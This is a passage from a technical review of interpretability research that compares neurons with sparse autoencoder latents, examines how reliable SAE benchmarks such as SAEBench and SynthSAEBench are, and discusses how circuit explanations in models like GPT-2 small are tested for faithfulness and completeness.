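Most work since 2023 has assumed that latents are easier to understand than neurons, and Paulo and colleagues found that latents scored significantly higher. In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in Anthropic's fellowship program argued that neurons had been underrated.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two poles. Another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2–4%. Cammarata started OpenAI's neuron-labeling project, which in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

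The two figures are not directly comparable because the models, tools and criteria have all changed. Cammarata argues that many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things had started with one concept and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Such an account can explain why a neuron responds to inputs that look unrelated, but it also gives the rater more freedom to count several things as one. Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how far down the range of activations the rater looks. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

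The companion paper relies less on such judgments. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. This tests *functional sparsity*, or how few units the model needs at any one time. The result shows how many neurons researchers would have to understand, but not whether they can understand them.

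The team also grouped each neuron's activations by which earlier components caused them and which later ones used them. Most neurons had only one group, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in several ways.

Given a neuron's description, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison was with random text, though, so a broad description could score well for the same reason as "the word *stop*". In a more demanding test, Goodfire ablated the neuron and replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. At high activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The test is strong evidence for a description because the predictions must be good enough for the rest of the model to use. Paulo and Belrose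 report mostly negative results from an earlier attempt to run a model on predicted SAE activations, but that attempt replaced many latents, while Goodfire tested single neurons.

The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Writing such texts from a wrong description would be hard, but a description that passes this test can still omit some of what activates the neuron.

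In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) make a different argument, based on neurons' outputs. When an MLP neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to produce "John", though the inputs seem unrelated. An existing automated description of the neuron's inputs did not mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

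This answers part of the older evidence against neurons, which came mostly from looking at inputs. The BERT result is also weaker evidence against the 2026 claims than it seems, because its "neurons" were the 768 numbers in the final layer's summary of a sentence, while the recent papers study units inside the MLPs. *Towards Monosemanticity* did study MLP neurons, but in a one-layer model much smaller than current ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* separately supports the 2026 claims with evidence that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

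However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, were harder to understand than principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and gave a less complete account of the network. Cammarata attributes such problems in early image models to flaws in their architecture, so this result is not conclusive for current language models.

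### From readable neurons to an explanation of behavior

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits the claim that larger models are sparser. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of conventional models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

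The same study found that Goodfire's figure excludes the one expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that processes every token, which Goodfire left intact. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, and it needs 12% if researchers rank all the neurons together. Both figures are still minorities, so the correction weakens the sparsity claim but doesn't refute it. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labeling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

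Even if every label were right, a person could not follow an explanation made up of 286,000 labeled neurons for a single token. Someone would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts. They take this to mean that a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. It also means that a correct label for one neuron is little help in predicting what the model will do if that neuron changes.

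The choice of texts matters here as much as it did for BERT. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers want interpretability most for unusual situations, where a model may do something nobody has seen before. The post proposes tests on material such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), nonsense text, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. Goodfire's accuracy figures are for predicting whether single neurons will be active, which is much easier than predicting the model's behavior.

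## Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders and how reliable they are

Researchers choosing between two SAE designs need to know how well each reproduces activations, how readable its latents are, and whether it gives separate concepts separate latents. This separation lets a researcher find, remove or change one concept without disturbing others. Before 2025, papers on new designs tested for this separation in different ways or not at all. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench so that researchers could run the same tests, and it has become the standard suite.

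The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with 20 to 1,000 active on an average token.

### The eight tests in SAEBench

| Test | What researchers do with the SAE | What gives a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Substitute its output for the model's activations | The model still predicts text well |
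| Automated interpretability | Have a language model label latents and predict from each label which texts activate the latent | The predictions are right |
| Sparse probing | Pick the one, two or five latents that best match a known concept and train a classifier on them alone | The classifier is accurate |
| Feature absorption | Look for words on which the main "starts with S" latent is weak and other latents carry the information | There are few such words |
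| RAVEL | Copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" | The model now places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French |
| Unlearning | Force latents for hazardous biology to negative values whenever they activate | The model fails biology questions and still answers others |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Set the latents for a misleading cue to zero | A biased classifier becomes less biased |
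| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Set the latents for one class to zero | The classifier for that class gets worse and the others do not |

SCR and TPP need more explanation, because most of the later criticism concerns them. SCR starts with a probe that researchers have deliberately trained on misleading data. In one version, every professor in the training biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the probe can rely on gender as well as profession. The researchers find the *N* latents most associated with gender, set them to zero, and test the probe on balanced data:

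SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If the biased probe is right 60% of the time, ablation raises this to 75%, and an unbiased probe reaches 90%, the score is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5.

TPP uses several classes, such as five professions, and trains one probe for each. The researchers zero the *N* latents that matter most for one class and compare the damage:

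TPP = accuracy lost by that class's probe − average accuracy lost by the other probes

If the probe for attorneys loses 12 percentage points and the others lose 3 on average, the score is 0.09. "TPP top-50" means the researchers zeroed 50 latents.

Karvonen and colleagues chose zeroing because it is a stricter test than steering. Amplifying a few latents can change a model's behavior even if the concept is spread over many others, but zeroing a few latents removes the concept only if they contain all of it.

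The team's main finding was that gains on the usual proxy metrics do not reliably lead to gains on tests closer to practical use. The Matryoshka SAEs discussed earlier did best on five of the eight tests, mostly with 40 to 200 active latents, despite their slightly worse reconstruction. Enlarging the dictionaries from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstruction and label scores for every design. However, absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction alone would have favored larger dictionaries and passed over the Matryoshka design, which separated concepts best.

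Matryoshka often lost its lead with more than 200 active latents, and on Pythia-160M it had no lead on SCR. The team suspects that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work.

The phrase "practical performance" overstates what the other tests measure, since most of them are proxies too. Unlearning is the closest to a practical task, but only one of the available question sets could be used, because Gemma 2 2B scored too poorly on the rest. Several tests also need labeled concepts, so they examine only a small fraction of each dictionary's latents. The team advises against combining the results into a single score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

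### SynthSAEBench, where the features are known

SAEBench cannot establish whether a Matryoshka SAE's latents are closer to the features that Gemma uses. SynthSAEBench allows that comparison on artificial activations built from known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give each of its 16,384 features a direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each activation, a program selects the active features and their strengths, multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, and adds up the results. On average, 34 features are active at a time.

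The program also imitates some complications of real data. A few features are common and most are rare. About two-thirds of features belong to trees of nested features, in which siblings such as "dog" and "bird" cannot occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of dictionaries for real language models.

Two scores compare an SAE with the truth. The first pairs latents with true features, one to one, and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. This report will call it *direction match*. The second, F1, measures how well each latent detects its closest feature. It counts both misses and false alarms:

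F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If a feature is active 100 times, and its latent is active on 90 of those occasions and 14 others, there are 10 misses and 14 false alarms. F1 is then 180/(180 + 14 + 10), or about 0.88. Matryoshka had the best average F1 of the SAE designs tested, also about 0.88. Allowing more active latents reduced misses but added false alarms.

Ordinary probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974. Unlike the SAEs, the probes were trained with the correct labels, so the gap is not a fair comparison of the methods. The probes' score does show that the activations contained the information and that a linear method could extract it.

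Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement for SAEs. Every feature in it is a linear direction, as SAE designs assume, yet SAEs still make many of the same mistakes on it that they make on real models. The researchers conclude that better designs and training could help.

A good score is harder to interpret, because the benchmark's designers had to guess how many features a real model has, how strongly they overlap and how often they occur together. Real models may also contain structure that nobody has thought to imitate. The ranking of autoencoder designs can also change with the set-up. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on the same benchmark with their own settings and a different measure of recovery. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included, had the highest recovery score, 0.64 with 20 active latents. Matryoshka had the lowest, 0.31,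 although it explained 77% of the variance.

### How much a score changes between runs

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) is an audit of SAEBench by a researcher who had worked on both benchmarks. It examined the tests meant to measure general quality, including *sae-probes*, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. It left out unlearning, which needs a chat model, and absorption, which looks for one specific fault.

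Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the five scores was noise. The SAE had about 65,000 latents and came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
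| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies when researchers run a test once on each of two SAEs. If a single score has a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of *s*√2. For 95% confidence, Chanin multiplies this by 2.78. The usual multiplier is 1.96, but five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, so the test needs a wider margin:

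minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93 × *s*

For TPP top-50, the threshold for comparing single runs is 3.93 × 0.021 = 0.083. Suppose one SAE scores 0.09 and another scores 0.15. The second score is two-thirds higher, but the difference of 0.06 is below the threshold, so one run of each gives no good reason to think the second SAE is better. If the researchers ran the test five times on each SAE and compared the averages, the threshold would be about 0.03, and a difference of 0.06 would exceed it.

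These thresholds are a rough guide for other SAEs. For TPP top-50, the standard deviation was 0.003 on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.025 on a smaller one for Gemma. The threshold would therefore be about 0.01 for the first SAE and 0.10 for the second. A team with a close result would have to measure the noise on its own SAEs.

### Only seven of 34 scores separated similar SAEs

Training an SAE also involves chance, which the five reruns did not measure, so Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many smaller portions of the dictionary had to reconstruct the activation at each training step. Papers on new designs often compare SAEs about as similar as these.

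Chanin divided the variation in each of 34 scores into parts due to the variant, the training seed, and changes during training. In simulations with pure noise, the variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the real scores exceeded 20%. Four were basic measures: two forms of reconstruction error, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, and the share of latents that were alive. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score.

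On sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%. On SCR top-10, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. That would happen 38% of the time if the best variant were random, so a researcher who trained each variant once and reported the best one could easily have reported a chance result.

The four variants may be about equally good at finding features, in which case a good test should not separate them. Nobody has the ground truth needed to check this. Even if they are equally good, a paper that reported a single-seed win on such a test would have little evidence for its design.

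Rankings from different tests agreed more when the SAEs differed more. When Chanin compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at two sparsity levels, the average correlation between rankings was 0.44. Among the four similar variants it was 0.08, which is almost no agreement.

### TPP and SCR can get worse as an SAE trains

Chanin also scored 28 snapshots of each of those four more varied SAEs over 1.5 billion tokens of training. Most scores rose during training. TPP rose for all four SAEs when the test zeroed 10 latents or fewer, but fell for all four when it zeroed 50 or more. SCR top-10, a standard setting, fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The faster decline adds up to about 0.09 over the run, which is large compared with the Gemma Scope SAE's score of 0.174 on the same test.

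Chanin treats these declines as a clear sign of a bad metric, but they don't quite prove it, because an SAE could get better at reconstruction while getting worse at separating concepts. Absorption shows how training can favor one at the expense of the other. To find out whether a falling score is correct, researchers need SAEs of known quality.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The audit could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL in this way because they need real language. A good test should rank the 35 SAEs in roughly the same order as direction match does. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

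| Test | Latents used | Correlation with direction match |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | +0.87 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 |

With 500 latents, SCR tended to give better SAEs lower scores. With 10 latents it did much better, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs still scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from 4,096 of the true features.

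The top-10 score on Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) was almost unrelated to direction match. The top-500 score was related to it, but on Gemma that score falls during training, so neither setting passes both the direction-match check and the training check.

Sparse probing performed best, but its scores saturate easily. With 16 latents and single features, nearly every SAE was more than 99% accurate, even though direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test is therefore useful for identifying a poor SAE but less useful for ranking good ones.

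These correlations partly depend on how SynthSAEBench generates its data. In three altered versions, the correlation for SCR top-10 ranged from −0.10 to +0.90. Each version had only five trained SAEs, so the exact values are unreliable, but a trustworthy test should not vary this much.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which had done well on both, but their lead on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL still supports it.

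One of the audit's own checks is a reason for caution about the advice. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its decoder, so each latent was active on the same texts as before but had another latent's direction. The resulting dictionary is useless for reconstructing or editing anything. Its sparse probing score was 0.857, against 0.858 for the original, and its automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. Both tests depend only on when latents are active, so they cannot detect wrong directions. SCR, however, fell from 0.208 to about zero, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. Without SCR and TPP, RAVEL would be the only test in the audit, apart from reconstruction, that checks the directions. SAEBench's version of RAVEL covers only a few facts about cities and Nobel laureates.

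### Random and frozen SAEs as baselines

SAE scores should also be compared with those of an SAE with entirely random weights. Chanin adjusted a random SAE to have the usual number of active latents, and it reached an accuracy of 0.744 on sparse probing with five latents, a task where random guessing is right half the time. The real SAE scored 0.858. On automated interpretability, the random SAE scored 0.694 and the real one 0.790. A dictionary contains thousands of latents, and some of them will match almost any concept fairly well by chance.

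Korznikov and colleagues built harder baselines by keeping one part of an SAE random and training the rest. Two were described earlier as tests of reconstruction: the *frozen decoder*, whose directions stay random, and the *soft-frozen decoder*, whose directions must stay close to their random starting points. The third, the *frozen encoder*, randomly fixes the activation patterns each latent responds to, and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained. The team trained all three on 500 million tokens, the same number as the normal SAEs.

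These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds:

| Version | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

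According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But the two baseline scores come from different SAEs, and no single baseline did well on everything. The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE on probing but did badly on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on RAVEL but trailed it on probing.

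Across two models, three layers and two designs, the trained SAEs were also significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. In the later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on RAVEL, so the test could barely distinguish good SAEs from bad ones on that layer.

Defenders of SAEs can also object that the baselines are not really random. Training still adjusts the encoder of a frozen-decoder SAE, and the decoder directions of a soft-frozen SAE can still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues partly answered the second point by raising the minimum cosine similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves the directions much less room to change. The sparse probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the RAVEL score from 0.73 to 0.68, so most of the score does not depend on large changes of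 direction.

Another possible defense is that SAEs learn features collectively, so that a group of latents represents a concept even if no single latent does. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label, steer and ablate latents one at a time, which makes sense only if single latents mean something. They also point to sparse probing with five latents, where the best baseline came within 3% to 8% of the trained SAE. This probing result is weak evidence against the collective view, because five latents are a small group and the trained SAE's lead on Gemma's middle layer was larger with five latents than with one.

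The team presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. It proposes that anyone introducing a new design should train all three baselines on the same data, run on them every test that is supposed to demonstrate good features, repeat this with several seeds, and report the gap for each test separately. Published results suggest that this would be a demanding standard. For sparse probing with one latent, SAEBench used single values from Gemma's residual stream as a baseline, and these scored 0.65. Every SAE in the suite beat that score comfortably, but so does a frozen decoder, which scores 0.69.

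### SAEs trained on random transformers

The baselines so far randomize the SAE. Researchers can also train a normal SAE on a transformer with random weights. If an SAE's latents are supposed to reveal what a model has learned, this SAE should score badly, because the transformer has learned nothing.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that label scores do not distinguish SAEs trained on a trained transformer from SAEs trained on a random one. This is probably because text itself has structure. Even a random transformer produces different activations for different words, so an SAE can find latents that respond to one word or a few related ones, and a judge can easily describe those latents. A high label score may therefore reflect patterns in the text that the model has not learned.

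Karvonen and colleagues got a more favorable result when they compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on the same model before any training. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR. Those for the untrained model did about as well as single values from the residual stream, or worse, which suggests that they did not find abstract concepts. However, the label scores were only slightly higher for the trained model.

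TPP scores were higher for the random model than for the trained one. The team warns against reading much into this, because SAEBench was designed to compare SAEs for the same model. Ordinary probes were right 94% of the time on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so the tests started from different levels. The same problem affects the favorable results. Some of the trained model's lead on sparse probing must come from its activations containing more information about the concepts, regardless of the SAE.

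The random transformer is thus a serious problem for label scores and a smaller one for tests that use known concepts. A team that presents readable latents as evidence of what a model has learned should also check how readable the latents are for a transformer with random weights.

### Whether two seeds find the same features

If an SAE discovers features that really exist in a model, retraining it with a different seed should produce mostly the same ones. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that only about 30% of features were shared between such runs. Song and colleagues proposed making consistency a standard measure. Their score works like direction match in SynthSAEBench, but it compares the latents of two SAEs because the true features are unknown.

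The 70% of latents that don't overlap could still represent real features. If a model has far more features than the dictionary has latents, two SAEs could each find a different selection of them. A concept could also have one latent in the first SAE and three narrower ones in the second.

Different seeds may also produce different dictionaries for less favorable reasons. Korznikov and colleagues note that, without strong assumptions about the data, there is no mathematical guarantee that only one dictionary fits it, so several quite different dictionaries could reconstruct the same activations equally well. They also observed that one of their SAEs explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. If many directions stay near where they started, different seeds will produce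 different dictionaries.

A researcher who finds a "French text" latent can check it by training a second SAE with a different seed and looking for the latent again. If it does not reappear, any claim about the model that depends on it is doubtful. If it does, it is less likely to be an accident of the seed, but both latents could still have the same flaw. The sparsity penalty that causes absorption is the same in every run, so both could be inactive on French legal prose.

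## Whether a circuit accounts for a behavior

A correct label for a neuron or latent does not explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. Researchers who study circuits try to fill that gap. To check a candidate circuit for a behavior, such as completing one kind of sentence, they usually disable everything outside it and measure how much of the behavior remains. (Attribution graphs, which trace how a model reached one particular answer, need other checks.)

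### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-studied case is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer version of GPT-2. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the *logit difference*, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it converts scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

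The proposed circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Its main path has three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
2. Other heads bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the last group of heads away from "John".
3. The last group, called name movers, attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output.

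The 26 attention heads explain how the names move through the model, but not what the MLPs contribute. The team left all the MLPs in place, and the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. The first, *faithfulness*, is that the circuit should do the task about as well as the whole model when everything else is ablated. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

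A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model does. If a model has two separate mechanisms that can each do the task alone, a circuit containing only one of them would still be perfectly faithful. Researchers test a circuit's *completeness* by removing the same components from the circuit and from the whole model, then comparing their scores again. In this example, removing the circuit's mechanism from both would make the circuit fail, but the model would still succeed by using the other mechanism.

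GPT-2 small does have backup components of this kind. When the team ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. It then checked whether the circuit was still missing anything, but 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Removing random subsets, or whole groups such as the name movers, produced similar scores in the circuit and the model. A greedy search, which chose heads one at a time to make the scores diverge, found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's full score. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and the team could not say what the sets of heads that produced these gaps had in common.

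*Minimality* requires every component to be necessary. Removing a head has little effect if a backup can replace it, so a component passes if removing it affects the score after some others have been removed. All of the circuit's components passed, although removing some of them changed the score by only about 1% of the model's total.

The researchers also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the "negative" heads, which push against the right answer. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, so faithfulness alone was no reason to prefer the full circuit. The simpler circuit did worse when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

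Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction. If the model works by excluding the repeated name, a passage that repeats both names should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%). This is good evidence for the general idea because the team had not used such inputs to find the circuit. However, they concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

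### What researchers put in place of the missing parts

Many later papers use a normalized version of faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(model) − m(all ablated))

Here *m* is a score on the task, such as the logit difference. A circuit scores 1, or 100%, if it matches the model, and 0 if it does no better than a model with everything ablated. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's *m* by the model's, which gives the same result when the fully ablated model's *m* is zero.

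The result depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Take an invented circuit that researchers test in two ways:

| Ablation | m(circuit) | m(all ablated) | m(model) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 / 3.0 = 87% |
| Zero | 1.4 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.2 / 3.3 = 36% |

The same circuit has to do more in the second row than in the first. *Mean ablation* replaces a component's output with its average over a set of inputs. This removes whatever varies among those inputs, such as which names they contain, and keeps whatever they share, such as the fact that a name should come next. *Zero ablation* removes both, so the circuit must also supply the fact that a name should come next. Zero ablation can also push the model into states that never occur in normal use, so some of the drop may be damage unrelated to the task. *Resample ablation* replaces the component's output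 with its output on one other input, such as the same sentence with different names. Like mean ablation, it preserves what the inputs share.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue that a task has no single best circuit until researchers specify the ablation. They demonstrate this with very small transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. One program calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection in its model carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information unchanged, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation removes it and the model fails.

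An earlier study had graded three automated search methods based on resampling, using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer instead and had all three methods search over connections, every method scored perfectly.

Normalized scores can also fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied how models read temporarily ambiguous sentences. One of its circuits in Pythia-70M scored 3.48, meaning that it favored one reading far more strongly than the model did. That score is no better than a low one, such as the 0.07 of a circuit in a Gemma model, because a faithful circuit should reproduce the model's preference at its actual strength.

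### Nodes, edges and averages

Researchers can ablate the parts of a model outside a circuit by node or by edge. *Node ablation* replaces a component's output for every later component that uses it. *Edge ablation* replaces the output for only one later component, which cuts a single connection. Edge ablation is better suited to testing claims about how components are connected, but it is harder to implement and takes more compute.

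Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit with different settings. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections (edges) but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges instead raised the score substantially, and the median was well over 100% when the test also used the token positions specified in the original paper. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and they also fell when ablation was applied at every position in the sentence. Some combinations gave scores below zero. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same combination of settings. MIB, a later benchmark, standardizes such choices so that scores can be compared, but this does not show that its choices are correct.

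Even the order of the arithmetic can change the score. Suppose a model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and a circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5. Adding them up before dividing gives 4.1/4.1, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 90% and 500%, which average 295%. The circuit is off by 0.4 on both prompts, but in opposite directions, so the errors cancel in the first method. The second method exaggerates the error on the second prompt because the model's logit difference there is so small.

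For the indirect-object circuit, averaging the percentages gave a much higher result than the published method, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Sentences that introduced the names in one order scored consistently higher than those that used the other order. The circuit thus matches the model on average partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

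### Causal scrubbing and hypothesis tests

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests which components matter, but not whether researchers understand what those components do. *Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests both. Researchers first state what information each part of the circuit uses. They then replace that part's activations with activations from other inputs that share this information but may differ in everything else. If the explanation is right, the model's behavior should not change.

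Wang and colleagues used the same logic in a narrower experiment to test their belief that the heads in the first step mainly pass on the *position* of the first "John", not the name. Substituting outputs from sentences with the repeated name in a different position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as tampering with the next group of heads directly. Changing the name but keeping the position reduced it by less than 8% as much. This supports their account of these heads more strongly than the faithfulness score does, because that score would be the same if the heads passed on something else.

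Full causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues consider the method rigorous but often impractical, and they left path-by-path tests out of their comparison.

Another problem is that nobody has established how high a faithfulness score needs to be. Hypothesis tests address this by having researchers state a precise claim and calculate how unlikely their results would be if it were true. For example, if a circuit and a model were equally good at a task, each should do better on about half of the inputs. If the model did better on 70 out of 100, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times, even if the average scores were close.

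In 2024 Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed formal tests of whether a circuit preserves a behavior, whether the behavior is localized in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. In another paper from that year, researchers searched for inputs on which published circuits behave differently from the full model, and found that the indirect-object circuit can fail on ordinary sentences. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) sum up this work in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, writing that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency (whether the circuit is enough for the behavior) and necessity (whether the model needs the circuit for the behavior).

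A failed test is not always a serious problem, though the size of the difference between the circuit and the model still matters. With enough data, a strict test of equivalence will reject any circuit that differs from the model at all, and every useful simplification differs somewhat.

### Different circuits for the same behavior

Two 2025 studies by Méloux and colleagues challenged the common practice of writing about "the" circuit for a task, as if there were only one. One found that the scores many search methods use to rank connections vary greatly from input to input. The other examined tiny networks trained on logical functions, where the team could list every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behavior without error, many had more than one valid interpretation, and the number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

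Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in language models. They used a longer version of the repeated-sequence task described earlier, with unrelated words between the two copies. They built prompts from words in four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed set. For each of these five conditions, they drew three samples of prompts and ran ACDC on each sample. ACDC is an automated method that removes connections that barely affect the output. They repeated this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

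The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, two circuits from different samples of the same word-frequency band shared, on average, 38.5% of the connections found in either one. For circuits from different bands, the average was 36.6%. Most of the variation therefore came from the choice of sample, and word frequency added little.

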